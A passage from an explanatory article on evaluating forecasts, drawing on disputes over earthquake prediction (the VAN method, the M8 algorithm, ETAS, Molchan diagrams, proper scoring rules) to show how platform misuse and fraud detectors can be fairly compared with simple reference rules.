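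The test also moves the earthquakes to different dates but leaves the alarms in place. Suppose an earthquake off Chile on March 3 set off an alarm there until March 24. In a shuffled catalogue, the same earthquake might happen in November. The rule would then raise the alarm in November, but the test keeps it in March, with no earthquake to prompt it.

Published claims have rested on similar assumptions. Luen and Stark cite Wyss and Burford, who said in 1987 that an unusual lull in small earthquakes had let them predict a magnitude 4.6 earthquake near Stone Canyon, California, about a year ahead. Wyss and Burford put the probability of succeeding by luck below 5%, but their calculation assumed that earthquakes strike independently and at a steady rate. The significance claimed for the M8 algorithm, a method for predicting the largest earthquakes, also did not account for the way earthquakes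 cluster in time.

Some evaluators try to fix the test by first deleting aftershocks from the catalogue, which seismologists call *declustering*. Seismologists have no agreed method for this, and the choice of method can change the test's result.

Luen and Stark recommend using the earthquakes that actually happened instead of imaginary catalogues, and comparing how many the forecaster predicted with how many a simple rule predicted. The result depends on which rule the evaluator chooses. A prediction implies that an earthquake is temporarily more likely than normal, so a test has to define "normal", as Jackson argues in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*. If normal includes aftershocks, a forecaster gets no credit for expecting them.

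### The dispute over the Greek predictions

In 1981 three physicists at the University of Athens, P. Varotsos, K. Alexopoulos and K. Nomicos, began reporting weak electric signals in the ground before earthquakes in Greece. Their method became known by their initials, VAN, and they claimed early on that signals and earthquakes corresponded one to one. Most of the later argument was about the predictions they issued between January 1987 and November 1989.

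The two sides disagreed about how many of these predictions had come true. The VAN group had used several limits for how far off a prediction could be and still count. Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, tried the various limits on the same 29 predictions. With an allowance of 0.7 units of magnitude, between one and 28 predictions counted as correct, depending on the other limits.

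| | Within 30 km | Within 120 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 11 days | 1 | 20 |
| Within 22 days | 4 | 28 |

Even these counts were generous in one respect. Twenty of the predictions named two alternative places and magnitudes, and Mulargia and Gasperini accepted either.

The VAN group denied that it had chosen its limits to fit the results. In *Reply to “A few considerations for ascribing statistical significance to earthquake predictions”*, Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996) wrote that the group had published the limits a year before the test period. They said it had stretched the time limit afterwards in only two of 25 successful cases, both involving a type of signal that it had recognized as new well in advance. On the other side of the debate, Kagan and Jackson (1996), in *Statistical tests of VAN earthquake predictions*, called the question of which earthquakes count as predicted one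 of the key issues.

Mulargia and Gasperini concluded that chance could easily explain VAN's successes, but their test was too harsh. Tselentis and Melis (1996), in *A note on evaluating VAN earthquake predictions*, objected that even an ideal method would look like luck under it, and for the loosest limits they were right. The formula multiplies the 29 predictions by the 547 earthquakes that might have matched them, and then by the share of the 1,065-day period that one 22-day window covers. That gives about 328 hits expected by chance, so even a perfect record of 29 hits from 29 predictions would have failed the test.

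They also looked for earthquakes that came before the predictions. Within 30 kilometers and 11 days, only one prediction was followed by a matching earthquake, but nine were preceded by one. The VAN group seems to have often issued predictions for places where an earthquake had just struck. Because earthquakes cluster, such predictions will score some hits even without foresight.

Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, tested that possibility. He used the VAN group's updated limits and, because the group had not settled on a distance limit, set one of 100 kilometers. Seven earthquakes matched the group's predictions. Shuffled earthquake catalogues produced 3.26 matches on average, and seven or more only 3.6% of the time, so VAN passed the standard test.

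Kagan then tried an "automatic alarm", a rule that declares an alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, with larger and longer alarms for stronger earthquakes. By his formulas, the alarm after a magnitude 5 earthquake covers about 29 kilometers and lasts about 15 days, and the alarm after a magnitude 6 earthquake covers about 73 kilometers and lasts about 72 days. This rule also caught seven earthquakes, compared with an average of 2.20 in shuffled catalogues, and it needed no electrical measurements.

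The comparison was not quite even, because the automatic alarm went off 46 times while the VAN group made 28 predictions, and because Kagan picked the rule's two settings after some brief experimenting. He replied that VAN had at least six adjustable settings of its own. Philip Stark proposed a variant in which the evaluator tosses a biased coin after each earthquake and raises an alarm only if it lands heads. The evaluator can adjust the bias so that the rule raises about as many alarms as the forecaster did, and can repeat the tosses to find out how often clustering and luck together would do as well as the forecaster.

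Kagan also tried declustering. When he assumed short aftershock sequences, VAN kept six hits against an expected 2.5, which would happen by chance 3.3% of the time. When he assumed longer ones, it kept three against 2.1, which would happen by chance 35% of the time. Another evaluation's results also depended on how aftershocks were modelled. *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog* (1996) found that 67.9% of VAN's predictions succeeded, compared with 37.2% for random draws from the catalogue, a gap that would almost never occur by chance. But under one of its two models of aftershocks, VAN's rate fell to 48%, which chance would match about 8% of the time.

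The VAN group disputed Kagan's comparison. In *Reply to “VAN earthquake predictions”*, Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996) said that he had left out some of VAN's successes, and that his rule caught almost nothing but aftershocks while VAN caught mostly main shocks. They added in their *Reply to “Statistical tests of VAN earthquake predictions”* (1996) that declustering removes correct predictions of main shocks along with the aftershocks. For example, the largest of the seven earthquakes on Kagan's own list, a magnitude 6.0 shock in October 1988, drops out in the stricter version because a smaller one had struck nearby in September.

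Rhoades and Evison (1996), in *The VAN earthquake predictions*, judged the matter inconclusive. Evaluators had to decide parts of the VAN hypothesis for themselves, and they reached widely different answers. Kagan allowed that a real but weak connection might exist. Later, Jackson and Kagan (1998), in *VAN method lacks validity*, called the group's success a myth, and an international commission on earthquake forecasting, ICEF (2011), reported that further testing had not confirmed the group's claims.

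### A stronger reference for earthquakes

Kagan's automatic alarm is a crude picture of how earthquakes cluster. Seismologists have a much better one in the *epidemic-type aftershock sequence* model, or ETAS, which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988. ETAS treats earthquakes rather like infections, in that each one can set off others, which can set off more. In its simplest form,

expected rate now = *μ* + the sum, over all past earthquakes, of *k* × *g*

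where *μ* is a constant background rate, *k* grows steeply with the size of the past earthquake, and *g* shrinks with the time since it struck, roughly in inverse proportion. Fuller versions also reduce the effect with distance.

Suppose a district normally has one sizable earthquake every 100 days. A large shock then adds two expected earthquakes a day on day 1, 0.2 a day on day 10, and 0.02 a day on day 100. On day 10 a forecaster announces that another sizable earthquake will strike within a week, and one does. The chance of that was about 68%, even ignoring aftershocks of aftershocks, because the large shock adds about 1.06 expected earthquakes between day 10 and day 17 and the background rate adds 0.07. The forecaster looks skilled if judged by the background rate alone, which gives a chance of only 7%.

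The same model, ETAS, accounts for much of what people take for warning signs. According to ICEF, about 15% of main shocks worldwide are preceded by a foreshock of comparable size within ten days and 75 kilometers. In Italy and California, foreshocks are about as common as ETAS predicts, even though it doesn't distinguish between foreshocks, main shocks and aftershocks.

*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) shows how hard ETAS is to beat. Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted ETAS for official forecasting, and police forecasters have used it for crime. It has known flaws. It can't represent an earthquake that makes others less likely, and it usually spreads aftershocks evenly in all directions, although real ones tend to follow the fault. Yet none of the five neural network models that Stockman and colleagues tested on Californian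 earthquakes beat it.

All five had come with favorable claims about earthquake forecasting, but nobody had compared them with ETAS, the strongest simple competitor. Developers had mostly compared their networks with each other or with simpler models that left out either time or space. A widely used Japanese test set also omitted November 2010 to December 2011 because the earthquake sequences were "too long", which removed the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake and its aftershocks.

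### Reference rules for misuse

A misuse detector needs a simple rule to beat, equivalent to the automatic alarm. The rules below are suggestions rather than an industry standard, and a company could apply any of them with records it probably already keeps.

| Rule | Why it could score hits without foresight |
| --- | --- |
| Flag every account that was flagged in the past 30 days | People who break a rule once may well do it again |
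| Flag every account that shares a payment card, phone number or device with a banned one | Banned users come back, and organized groups run many accounts |
| Flag the heaviest users | More messages mean more chances to break a rule |
| Flag every conversation that contains a word from a fixed list | Some people state a threat in plain words |
| For two weeks after a widely reported attack, flag every conversation about similar attacks | Imitation may rise along with curiosity |

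The hardest rule to beat will depend on the target event. Recent flags should predict repeated offenses such as spam and fraud fairly well. They will be worse at predicting murder, since few murderers have killed before. A better rule for murder might be to flag everyone the company has banned for violent content.

Banning also changes where offenses cluster. A fault can slip again after an earthquake, but a closed account can't be used for another offense. If the user returns, the next offense happens on a new account, and only a rule that links the two accounts will find it. The Tumbler Ridge killer's second account shows how hard it can be to link them.

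Circular labels can also make offenses look clustered when they aren't. If reviewers find more offenses on an account when they see an earlier flag, the recent-flag rule and any detector that uses past flags will look better than they are.

The company should choose the rule and its settings before the test, which Kagan did not do. The rule and the detector should also flag the same number of accounts. If the rule flags 50,000 and the detector flags 10,000, the company can keep the rule's 10,000 most recent or most active accounts, or use Stark's coin toss to choose which to keep.

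A company that wanted a rule closer to ETAS could give each account a running score. The score would start at the usual offense rate for accounts with that much activity. Each past offense would add to it, with serious offenses adding more and every offense counting less as time passes. Offenses by linked accounts would add a smaller amount.

### A detector that only looks good

Suppose a company with a million accounts wants to predict which of them will commit fraud in July. On June 30 its detector flags 10,000 accounts. In July 2,000 accounts commit fraud, including 721 of those flagged, and the company later identifies all 2,000 correctly. These figures are invented.

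The detector's precision was 7.2% and the base rate was 0.2%, so its flags were correct 36 times as often as random flags would have been. Ten thousand random flags would have produced about 20 hits.

The company then tries the recent-flag rule, which picks the 10,000 accounts that it flagged for fraud in June and only warned. Of these, 800 commit fraud in July, which is 79 more than the detector found with the same number of flags.

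Of the detector's flags, 9,000 were on accounts that had already received a warning. Of those accounts, 720 committed fraud, or 8%, the same rate as for warned accounts in general. The other 1,000 flags were on accounts with a clean June, and one of these committed fraud. Picking 1,000 clean accounts at random would have found 1.2 fraudulent ones on average. The detector had learned to identify accounts that the company had already caught, but it did no better than chance at predicting which of them would offend again.

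### When a simple rule is good enough

A simple rule may be well worth using. Governments publish aftershock forecasts because people want them, even though the forecasts rest on well-known patterns. In the fraud example, the company should use the rule, because it picks out accounts that commit fraud at 40 times the average rate, but it should not credit the detector with foresight. If the detector adds nothing to the rule, the company can stop running it, which saves money and avoids scanning everyone's conversations.

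A detector that only ties with a rule may still be worth keeping. Fraudsters who learn that a warning brings extra scrutiny can abandon the account and open another, but a detector that responds to what people write might still catch them. The company would have to test this on people who are trying to evade the rule, because a tie on ordinary traffic doesn't show whether the detector would catch them.

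Simple rules also leave room for improvement. Luen and Stark's rule missed about 96% of the earthquakes by the stricter count. The recent-flag rule missed 60% of the July frauds and cannot catch an account's first offense.

### When the detector catches different events

Varotsos and Lazaridou made a better objection when they wrote that the number of successes is not a safe way to compare two methods. Two detectors can catch the same number of events but entirely different ones, and a detector that catches events the simple rule misses is valuable even if it doesn't catch more in total.

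A second invented detector for the same July frauds also flags 10,000 accounts and gets 800 hits, the same number as the rule. But 8,000 of its flags are on accounts that were clean in June.

| | Recent-flag rule | Original detector | Second detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hits | 800 | 721 | 800 |
| Flags on accounts that were clean in June | 0 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
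| Hits among those accounts | 0 | 1 | 640 |
| Hits expected there by picking at random | 0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |

The second detector finds 640 frauds that the rule could not have found, whereas random picking would find about ten. Together, the rule and the second detector would catch 1,440 of the 2,000 frauds with 18,000 flags. The overall totals do not show this added value. An evaluator has to group the accounts by the rule's output and check whether, within each group, the detector's flags catch more offenders than random flags would.

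If the reference produces a score for each case, the evaluator can build one forecast from that score alone and another from the score plus the detector's output, then compare them on new cases. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, did something similar by feeding ETAS's output into a neural network together with the recent history of earthquakes, including many small ones. The combined model forecast the timing of later earthquakes better than ETAS did, both in a 2016–2017 Italian sequence and in five American catalogues, at least when it could use the small earthquakes. The network had therefore learned something about timing that ETAS lacked. The combined model showed no consistent gain in forecasting magnitudes.

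The same question applies to the VAN predictions. Kagan's automatic alarm would also have caught four of the seven earthquakes on his list, because they struck soon after another one nearby. Three of these came within 20 days of a magnitude 5.8 shock in May 1988, when aftershocks were to be expected. The fourth was the magnitude 6.0 shock that declustering removed. The other three had no such forerunner by his stricter criterion, which makes them the strongest candidates for real predictions, but chance alone would have produced about two successes. If we restore the magnitude 6.0 shock and count four, chance would still do as well roughly one time in six. Three years of Greek earthquakes are too few to show whether VAN did better than chance.

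## Scoring alarms by what they catch and how much they cover

Comparing a detector with a rule that raises the same number of alarms is fair, but it tests the detector at only one setting. Most detectors give each case a score, and the company flags every case above some threshold. If the company sets the threshold low enough, it will flag every case and so catch every target event. An evaluator therefore has to look at both how many target events the detector catches and how many cases it flags at each threshold.

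### The Molchan diagram

Seismologists plot this on the *Molchan diagram*, which the Moscow mathematician G. Molchan introduced in the early 1990s. The horizontal axis shows *alarm coverage*, the share of everything watched that is under alarm. For earthquakes that is a share of space and time, and for a misuse detector it can be a share of accounts. The vertical axis shows the miss rate.

Suppose a company watches a million accounts, of which 20 turn out to be harmful. An evaluator ranks the accounts by the detector's score and starts with a threshold above every score. Coverage is zero and the miss rate is 100%, which is the top left corner of the diagram. As the evaluator lowers the threshold, each newly flagged account moves the point slightly to the right, and each harmful one also moves it down five percentage points. The curve ends in the bottom right corner, where every account is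 flagged and the miss rate is zero. The table gives some invented points on this curve.

| Accounts flagged | Coverage | Harmful accounts caught | Miss rate | Recall divided by coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01% | 2 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 75% | 250 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 8 | 60% | 40 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 12 | 40% | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 20 | 0% | 1 |

Someone who flags 30% of accounts at random will, on average, catch 30% of the harmful ones and miss 70%. Random strategies therefore lie on the diagonal between the two corners, and a detector that does better than random lies below it. The strategies at the corners take no skill either. Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008), in *Earthquake Prediction*, call the top left one "optimistic" and the bottom right one "pessimistic".

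The last column of the table is the *probability gain*, recall divided by coverage. With plain counting, it equals the ratio of precision to base rate in the earlier examples. The gain is highest at the strictest threshold, where the detector catches only two of the 20 accounts, so it means little unless the evaluator also reports coverage.

Seismologists also subtract coverage from recall, which gives 39 percentage points for the detector that flags 10,000 accounts. Molchan and Keilis-Borok interpret this difference as the share of events the forecaster caught other than by luck. When events are rare, the difference is almost identical to Peirce's score.

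### The ROC curve and the area skill score

Machine-learning researchers usually plot a *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic), which shows recall against the false positive rate. It is essentially the Molchan diagram turned upside down. The only other difference is that the false positive rate, unlike coverage, excludes the harmful accounts, which hardly matters when there are 20 in a million.

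People often summarize a ROC curve by the area under it. Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, proposed an equivalent for earthquakes called the *area skill score*, which is the area above the curve on a Molchan diagram. A perfect forecaster scores 1, random alarms score 1/2 on average, and a forecaster who ranks everything in exactly the wrong order scores 0.

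The score gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels that no company could use. Suppose detector A ranks eight of the 20 harmful accounts in its top 1% and all other accounts at random. Detector B ranks all 20 in its top half, scattered at random. B gets the higher score, 0.75 against about 0.70 for A. Yet a company that can review only 1% of accounts would catch eight harmful ones with A and, on average, fewer than one with B.

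The ranking of real forecasts can also depend on how much their alarms cover. Biondini, D'Orazio and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy*, tested a method that raises an alarm when larger tremors become unusually common relative to small ones. On Italian earthquakes from 2005 to 2022, the method did better than ETAS, the standard clustering model, when alarms covered less than about 2–4% of space and time, but worse when they covered a lot of it.

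Area scores are also unreliable when there are few events. Zechar and Jordan (2010), in *The Area Skill Score Statistic for Evaluating Earthquake Predictability Experiments*, worked out how far the scores of unskilled forecasters scatter around 1/2. With 20 independent events, an unskilled detector will score above 0.61 about 5% of the time, and with five events it will score above 0.71 just as often.

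### Weighting coverage by the reference rule

The diagonal represents random alarms, which are usually too easy to beat. An evaluator can make the diagonal represent the reference rule instead by measuring coverage differently.

If 90% of a country's earthquakes strike in its northern half, a forecaster who keeps the north under permanent alarm covers 50% of the map and catches 90% of the earthquakes. The gain, which is the share caught divided by the share covered, is 1.8, even though the forecaster cannot tell when an earthquake is coming. If the evaluator instead weights each region by the share of earthquakes normally expected there, the alarm covers 90% and the gain is 1.

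Molchan (2008) proves in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* that only this weighting puts every unskilled strategy on the diagonal. If the evaluator weights regions by area instead, unskilled strategies spread into a band around the diagonal, and some of them look skilled.

For accounts, the evaluator calculates weighted coverage by dividing the number of harmful accounts that the reference rule predicts among those flagged by the number it predicts on the whole platform. The detector that flags 10,000 accounts catches eight of the 20 harmful ones, so its recall is 40%. If many of the flagged accounts had recent warnings, a rule based on warnings might predict that seven of the 20 are among them. Weighted coverage would then be 35% rather than 1%, and the gain would fall from 40 to 1.14, because the detector caught only one more harmful account than the rule predicted.

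The same calculation separates the detectors in the July fraud example, which all flagged 1% of accounts.

| | Recent-flag rule | Original detector | Second detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| Gain with plain coverage | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Coverage weighted by the rule | 40% | 36% | 8.5% |
| Gain with weighted coverage | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

The second detector's weighted gain is much higher because most of its flags were on accounts that the rule considered safe.

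A weighted gain above 1 suggests that the detector adds something to the rule, but not that it could replace it. In the 20-account example, the 10,000 accounts that the rule ranks riskiest might include ten of the harmful ones, two more than the detector caught.

The result also depends on the reference forecast. Zechar and Jordan found that, in a ten-year experiment in predicting Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, neither a pattern-recognition method nor the official US hazard map did significantly better than a simple map of where earthquakes had struck before. *Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm* plots the same data with the hazard map as the reference. Both the pattern-recognition method and the simple map then do significantly better than the hazard map at miss rates below 50%.

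### The binomial test

Catching eight harmful accounts when the rule predicts seven could easily be luck. If *n* is the number of target events, *h* the number of hits and *c* the coverage, the probability of at least *h* hits by luck is

the sum, for *x* from *h* to *n*, of C(*n*, *x*) × *c*^*x* × (1 − *c*)^(*n* − *x*)

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* events out of *n*. This is the *binomial test*. It treats each event as the toss of a biased coin that lands under an alarm with probability *c*.

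With plain coverage of 1%, the probability of eight or more hits out of 20 by chance is about one in 90 billion. With weighted coverage of 35%, it is about 40%. At that coverage, the detector would have needed 12 hits to bring the probability below 5%.

The test assumes that the events are independent, so one hit doesn't make another more likely, but clustered events violate this assumption. Suppose the 20 harmful accounts belong to five fraud rings of four accounts each, and the detector always flags either a whole ring or none of it. The evaluator then has only five independent trials, and 12 hits means the detector caught three of the five rings. If the accounts were independent, the detector would get 12 or more hits by chance only 2% of the time, but it would catch three or more rings by chance 24% of the time.

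A company could reduce this problem by counting each ring as one event, if it can identify the rings. The test also treats the coverage as exact, although it is an estimate. Both problems affect one of the longest records in earthquake prediction.

### The M8 record

Soviet scientists developed the M8 algorithm in the 1980s to predict the world's largest earthquakes. It covers the main earthquake belts with overlapping circles, which have a radius of 668 kilometers when the target is magnitude 8 or more. Every six months it calculates seven measures of recent smaller earthquakes in each circle. If most of the measures are unusually high for that circle, M8 declares an alarm, which normally lasts five years.

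One of M8's creators and two US Geological Survey seismologists designed a public test of the algorithm on earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more. *A Test to Evaluate the Earthquake Prediction Algorithm, M8* (Healy, Kossobokov and Dewey, 1992) compares the test to a gambling game in which the player pays a dollar for each alarm in each six-month period and wins a fixed sum for every earthquake predicted.

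Healy and colleagues first ran M8 on data from 1985 to mid-1991. On average 22% of the circles were under alarm, and M8 caught six of ten earthquakes. If we take 22% as the coverage, a binomial test gives about a 1% chance of doing this well by luck. But when they randomly assigned the same number of alarms to the circles, a million times, the random alarms caught 4.4 earthquakes on average and six or more in 24% of the runs. Random alarms caught more than 22% of the earthquakes because the circles overlap, so most earthquakes fell inside several circles and an alarm in any one of them counted as a catch. The random alarms may have been too strong a baseline, since neighboring circles share many small earthquakes and probably tend to go on alarm together, which would make M8's alarms cover less area than random ones.

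Two of the four misses happened where an earlier large earthquake had switched off the alarm, so Healy and colleagues added a version of M8 that leaves alarms on. It would have caught eight of the ten earthquakes, which random alarms matched only 3% of the time. They warned that the 3% figure was not rigorous because they had designed the new version after seeing the data.

The best-known claim for M8 covers forecasts made in advance from 1992 to 1997. Kossobokov, Romashkova and colleagues (1999), in *Testing earthquake prediction algorithms*, reported on M8 and on a second algorithm, MSc, which shrinks M8's alarm areas but misses some additional earthquakes. They weighted coverage by where past earthquakes had struck.

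| Target | Method | Caught | Weighted coverage | Gain | Probability of doing as well by luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude 8.0 or more | M8 | 5 of 5 | 36% | 2.8 | 0.6% |
| Magnitude 8.0 or more | M8 with MSc | 4 of 5 | 18% | 4.4 | 0.4% |
| Magnitude 7.5 or more | M8 | 10 of 19 | 40% | 1.3 | 19% |
| Magnitude 7.5 or more | M8 with MSc | 5 of 19 | 13% | 2.0 | 8% |

The claim to have predicted four of the five great earthquakes comes from the second row. The results for magnitude 7.5 are much weaker, although they are based on more earthquakes.

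Kossobokov and colleagues calculated these probabilities with the binomial formula. Luen and Stark object that this method ignores clustering and, like the shuffled-catalogue test, holds the alarms fixed. M8 responds to rising activity, as a clustering rule does, so outperforming a long-term map of earthquakes doesn't show that it would outperform a clustering rule.

In *On the validation of earthquake-forecasting models* (2003), Marzocchi, Sandri and Boschi concluded that M8's forecasting ability was "very likely significantly overestimated". The dispute was partly about how to estimate coverage. Great earthquakes are so rare that nobody knows precisely how often to expect one in each circle, so seismologists estimate the rates from smaller earthquakes.

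Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, measured how much this uncertainty matters. The whole test area had 238 earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more from 1900 to 1984. With so few, they calculated, alarms with no skill could appear to catch over 30 percentage points more than their true coverage would justify. Using the 8,508 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more since 1977 reduced that margin to about five points.

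But counting smaller earthquakes can also distort the coverage estimate. In three of the 19 regions that Molchan and Romashkova compared, small earthquakes are unusually common relative to large ones. Counting them there exaggerates the expected number of great earthquakes by a factor of about three to five compared with other regions. M8 happened to keep two of those regions under alarm more than average, so simple counts overstated its coverage. Correcting for this lowered the coverage estimate for 1992 to 2009 from 38.8% to 32.5%.

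M8 caught 10 of the 18 earthquakes between magnitude 8.0 and 8.5 in those years. At a coverage of 32.5%, the gain is 1.7 and the probability of catching at least 10 by luck is 3.7%. At a coverage of 38.8%, that probability is about 11%. Molchan and Romashkova preferred the lower coverage, but their cautious estimate of the probability was 6.4% once they allowed for error in the rates. They noted that the next earthquake alone would change this estimate to 3.8% if M8 caught it or 9.4% if M8 missed it.

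The list of target events was also uncertain. M8's creators had never set an upper magnitude limit, and Molchan and Romashkova chose 8.5 afterwards, partly because the 2004 Sumatra earthquake seemed too large for the method. They also left out a 1995 earthquake near Iturup, in the Kuril Islands, which M8's website counted as a success. The catalogue listed it as magnitude 8.0 until 1997, then lowered it to 7.9.

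Their list shows that clustering can also make a forecaster look worse. Two great earthquakes struck a day apart in November 2000, and two more struck the Kuril Islands within two months of each other in 2006 and 2007. M8 missed all four. If we count each pair as one event, M8 caught 10 of 16, and random guessing would do as well only 1.3% of the time.

M8's later results are less impressive than its early ones. On the same list, it caught all four great earthquakes from 1992 to 1997 but only six of the 14 after that. If its coverage stayed near 32.5%, luck would produce six or more about 29% of the time. M8's developers have continued the test and say that 30 years of results rule out chance with over 99% confidence. Molchan and Romashkova more cautiously estimate that M8 catches about 20 percentage points more of the great earthquakes than luck would. That would be scientifically interesting,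 but, as they note, it is hard to find a user for an alarm 1,300 kilometers across.

### Choosing a threshold

Whether an alarm is useful depends on what it costs to raise one and what it costs to miss an event. Molchan and Keilis-Borok start from a simple formula:

total loss = cost of a miss × number of misses + cost of an alarm × number of alarms

The formula adds a penalty for every alarm, right or wrong. The loss is provably smallest if the forecaster raises an alarm whenever the probability of the event exceeds the penalty for an alarm divided by the penalty for a miss. When the penalty for a miss is much larger, this cutoff is nearly the same as the one given earlier for police referrals.

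A company that doesn't trust its detector's scores as probabilities can still compare thresholds by counting how many extra events each one catches. In the example with 20 harmful accounts, going from 1,000 flags to 10,000 catches three more.

| Change in the number of flags | Extra harmful accounts caught | Extra flags for each one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 100 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | 300 |
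| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 4 | 22,500 |

The company should stop at 1,000 flags if a miss is as bad as 1,000 alarms, but go on to 10,000 flags if a miss is as bad as 10,000 alarms. The average can mislead here, because the detector catches one harmful account per 1,250 flags over the full 10,000, but only one per 3,000 over the last 9,000.

A test of skill needs weighted counts, but these calculations use plain ones because a reviewer spends as long on an account that the reference rule already rated as risky as on any other. Maximizing recall minus weighted coverage would also be a poor way to set a threshold. By Molchan and Keilis-Borok's results, it would raise an alarm wherever the risk is even slightly above the reference rule's prediction.

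The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. The company can use one detector with a low threshold for sending accounts to reviewers and a much higher threshold for calling the police. It could also raise the threshold for calling the police on people whom a police visit is especially likely to harm, as Molchan and Keilis-Borok allow the losses from an alarm to differ between regions.

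The formula assumes that catching an event prevents all the loss it would cause. If police can stop only half of the attacks they are warned about, a hit prevents half as much loss on average, and the threshold for calling them should be twice as high. The simple rule also fails if switching an alarm on or off causes a loss of its own. Molchan and Keilis-Borok suggest including such a loss to avoid crying wolf. The best decision today then depends on which alarms are already running.

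## Scoring forecasts that give probabilities

A Molchan diagram depends only on the order in which a detector ranks accounts. Two detectors with the same ranking have the same curve, even if one gives the riskiest accounts a 50% chance of causing harm and the other gives them 0.1%. That difference matters to a company that calls the police whenever the chance exceeds 0.1%. An evaluator has to compare the probabilities with what happened to find out which are accurate.

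Most of the examples use an invented platform with a million accounts. The company expects 100 of them to commit a certain offense this year, a base rate of one in 10,000. A model gives 50,000 of the accounts a risk of one in 1,000 each, which adds up to 50 expected offenders. It gives the remaining 950,000 accounts a risk of about one in 19,000 each, which accounts for the other 50.

### Calibration

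A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as its forecasts imply. If the model is calibrated, about 50 of the 50,000 high-risk accounts should offend. If 40 do, the model slightly overstated the group's risk, and if only 10 do, it overstated the risk fivefold.

A classifier's score can look like a probability without being one in real use. If a laboratory test has equal numbers of dangerous and harmless accounts, and 90% of the accounts scoring 0.9 are dangerous, the same score means a risk of only about one in 1,100 on a platform where one account in 10,000 is dangerous.

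Checking calibration is harder when forecasts take thousands of values, because someone has to decide how to group them. In *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024) use the data to set the groups. They sort the cases by forecast, then merge neighboring groups until the observed rate never falls as the forecast rises. They tried this on five models that forecast Italian earthquakes a week ahead and found that several were poorly calibrated.

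A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. If 100 of a million accounts offend, a forecaster who gives every account a risk of one in 10,000 is calibrated but can't tell which accounts are more likely to offend.

### Proper scores

Scores for probability forecasts combine calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. The *Brier score* is the average of

(*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *log score* uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Written as a penalty, it is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Its unit is the *nat*, and doubling the probability given to the actual outcome improves the score by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Lower penalties are better in both cases.

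Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*. The expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

A simple score that lacks this property is a penalty equal to the distance between *p* and *x*. The expected penalty is *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), which is smallest at *p* = 0 for any event less likely than not. A forecaster who believed a user had a one in 1,000 chance of attacking someone would do best to say zero, and an evaluator who relied on this score would choose detectors that never warn about rare events.

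### Why the raw score says little

Even a proper score can mislead when events are rare. The Brier score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. On the invented platform, a forecast of zero for everyone scores 0.0001, because each of the 100 offenders adds a penalty of 1 and the total is averaged over a million accounts. That score looks close to perfect.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log penalty per account, in nats |
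| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero for everyone | 0.00010000 | Infinite |
| One in 10,000 for everyone | 0.00009999 | 0.001021 |
| The model, if 40 offenders are in its high-risk group | 0.00009997 | 0.000967 |
| The model, if 10 offenders are in its high-risk group | 0.00010002 | 0.001056 |

All the Brier scores round to 0.0001, so only the difference from a reference forecast is informative. With 40 offenders in the high-risk group, the model improves on the uniform forecast by about 0.02%. Even if the group had contained the 50 offenders the model predicted, the improvement would have been only 0.04%.

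*Earthquake forecasting* (Gertsik, Kelbert and Krichevets, 2013) proposes ranking methods by the information they gain as a share of the maximum possible gain. By a similar calculation, the model with 40 offenders removes about 5% of the uniform forecast's log penalty.

The two scores can also rank forecasts differently. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) give the example of an event with a true probability of one in 1,000, similar to one model's estimate for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, shortly before the destructive one of 2009. On average, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast above two in 1,000, because the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability. The log score depends on their ratio, so on average it penalizes a forecast of four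 times the true risk less than a forecast of a thousandth of it. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths.

Brehmer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking which decisions each score reflects. A squared-error score such as the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold at which someone might act. Their version of the log score, which applies to forecasts of expected earthquake numbers, weights each threshold by one over its value, so low thresholds count most. When they compared earthquake models for Italy, one model had the best squared-error score and a weighted average of three models had the best log-type score. A company that acts on risks of one in 1,000 has more reason to care about the log-type score.

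The log score's weakness is its infinite penalty when an event given zero probability happens. One offense by an account with a stated risk of zero would rank a detector last permanently, however good its other forecasts were. Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the problem. If an account with a stated risk of one in a billion offends, the model scores 11.5 nats worse than the uniform forecast, which cancels its gains from five offenders in the high-risk group.

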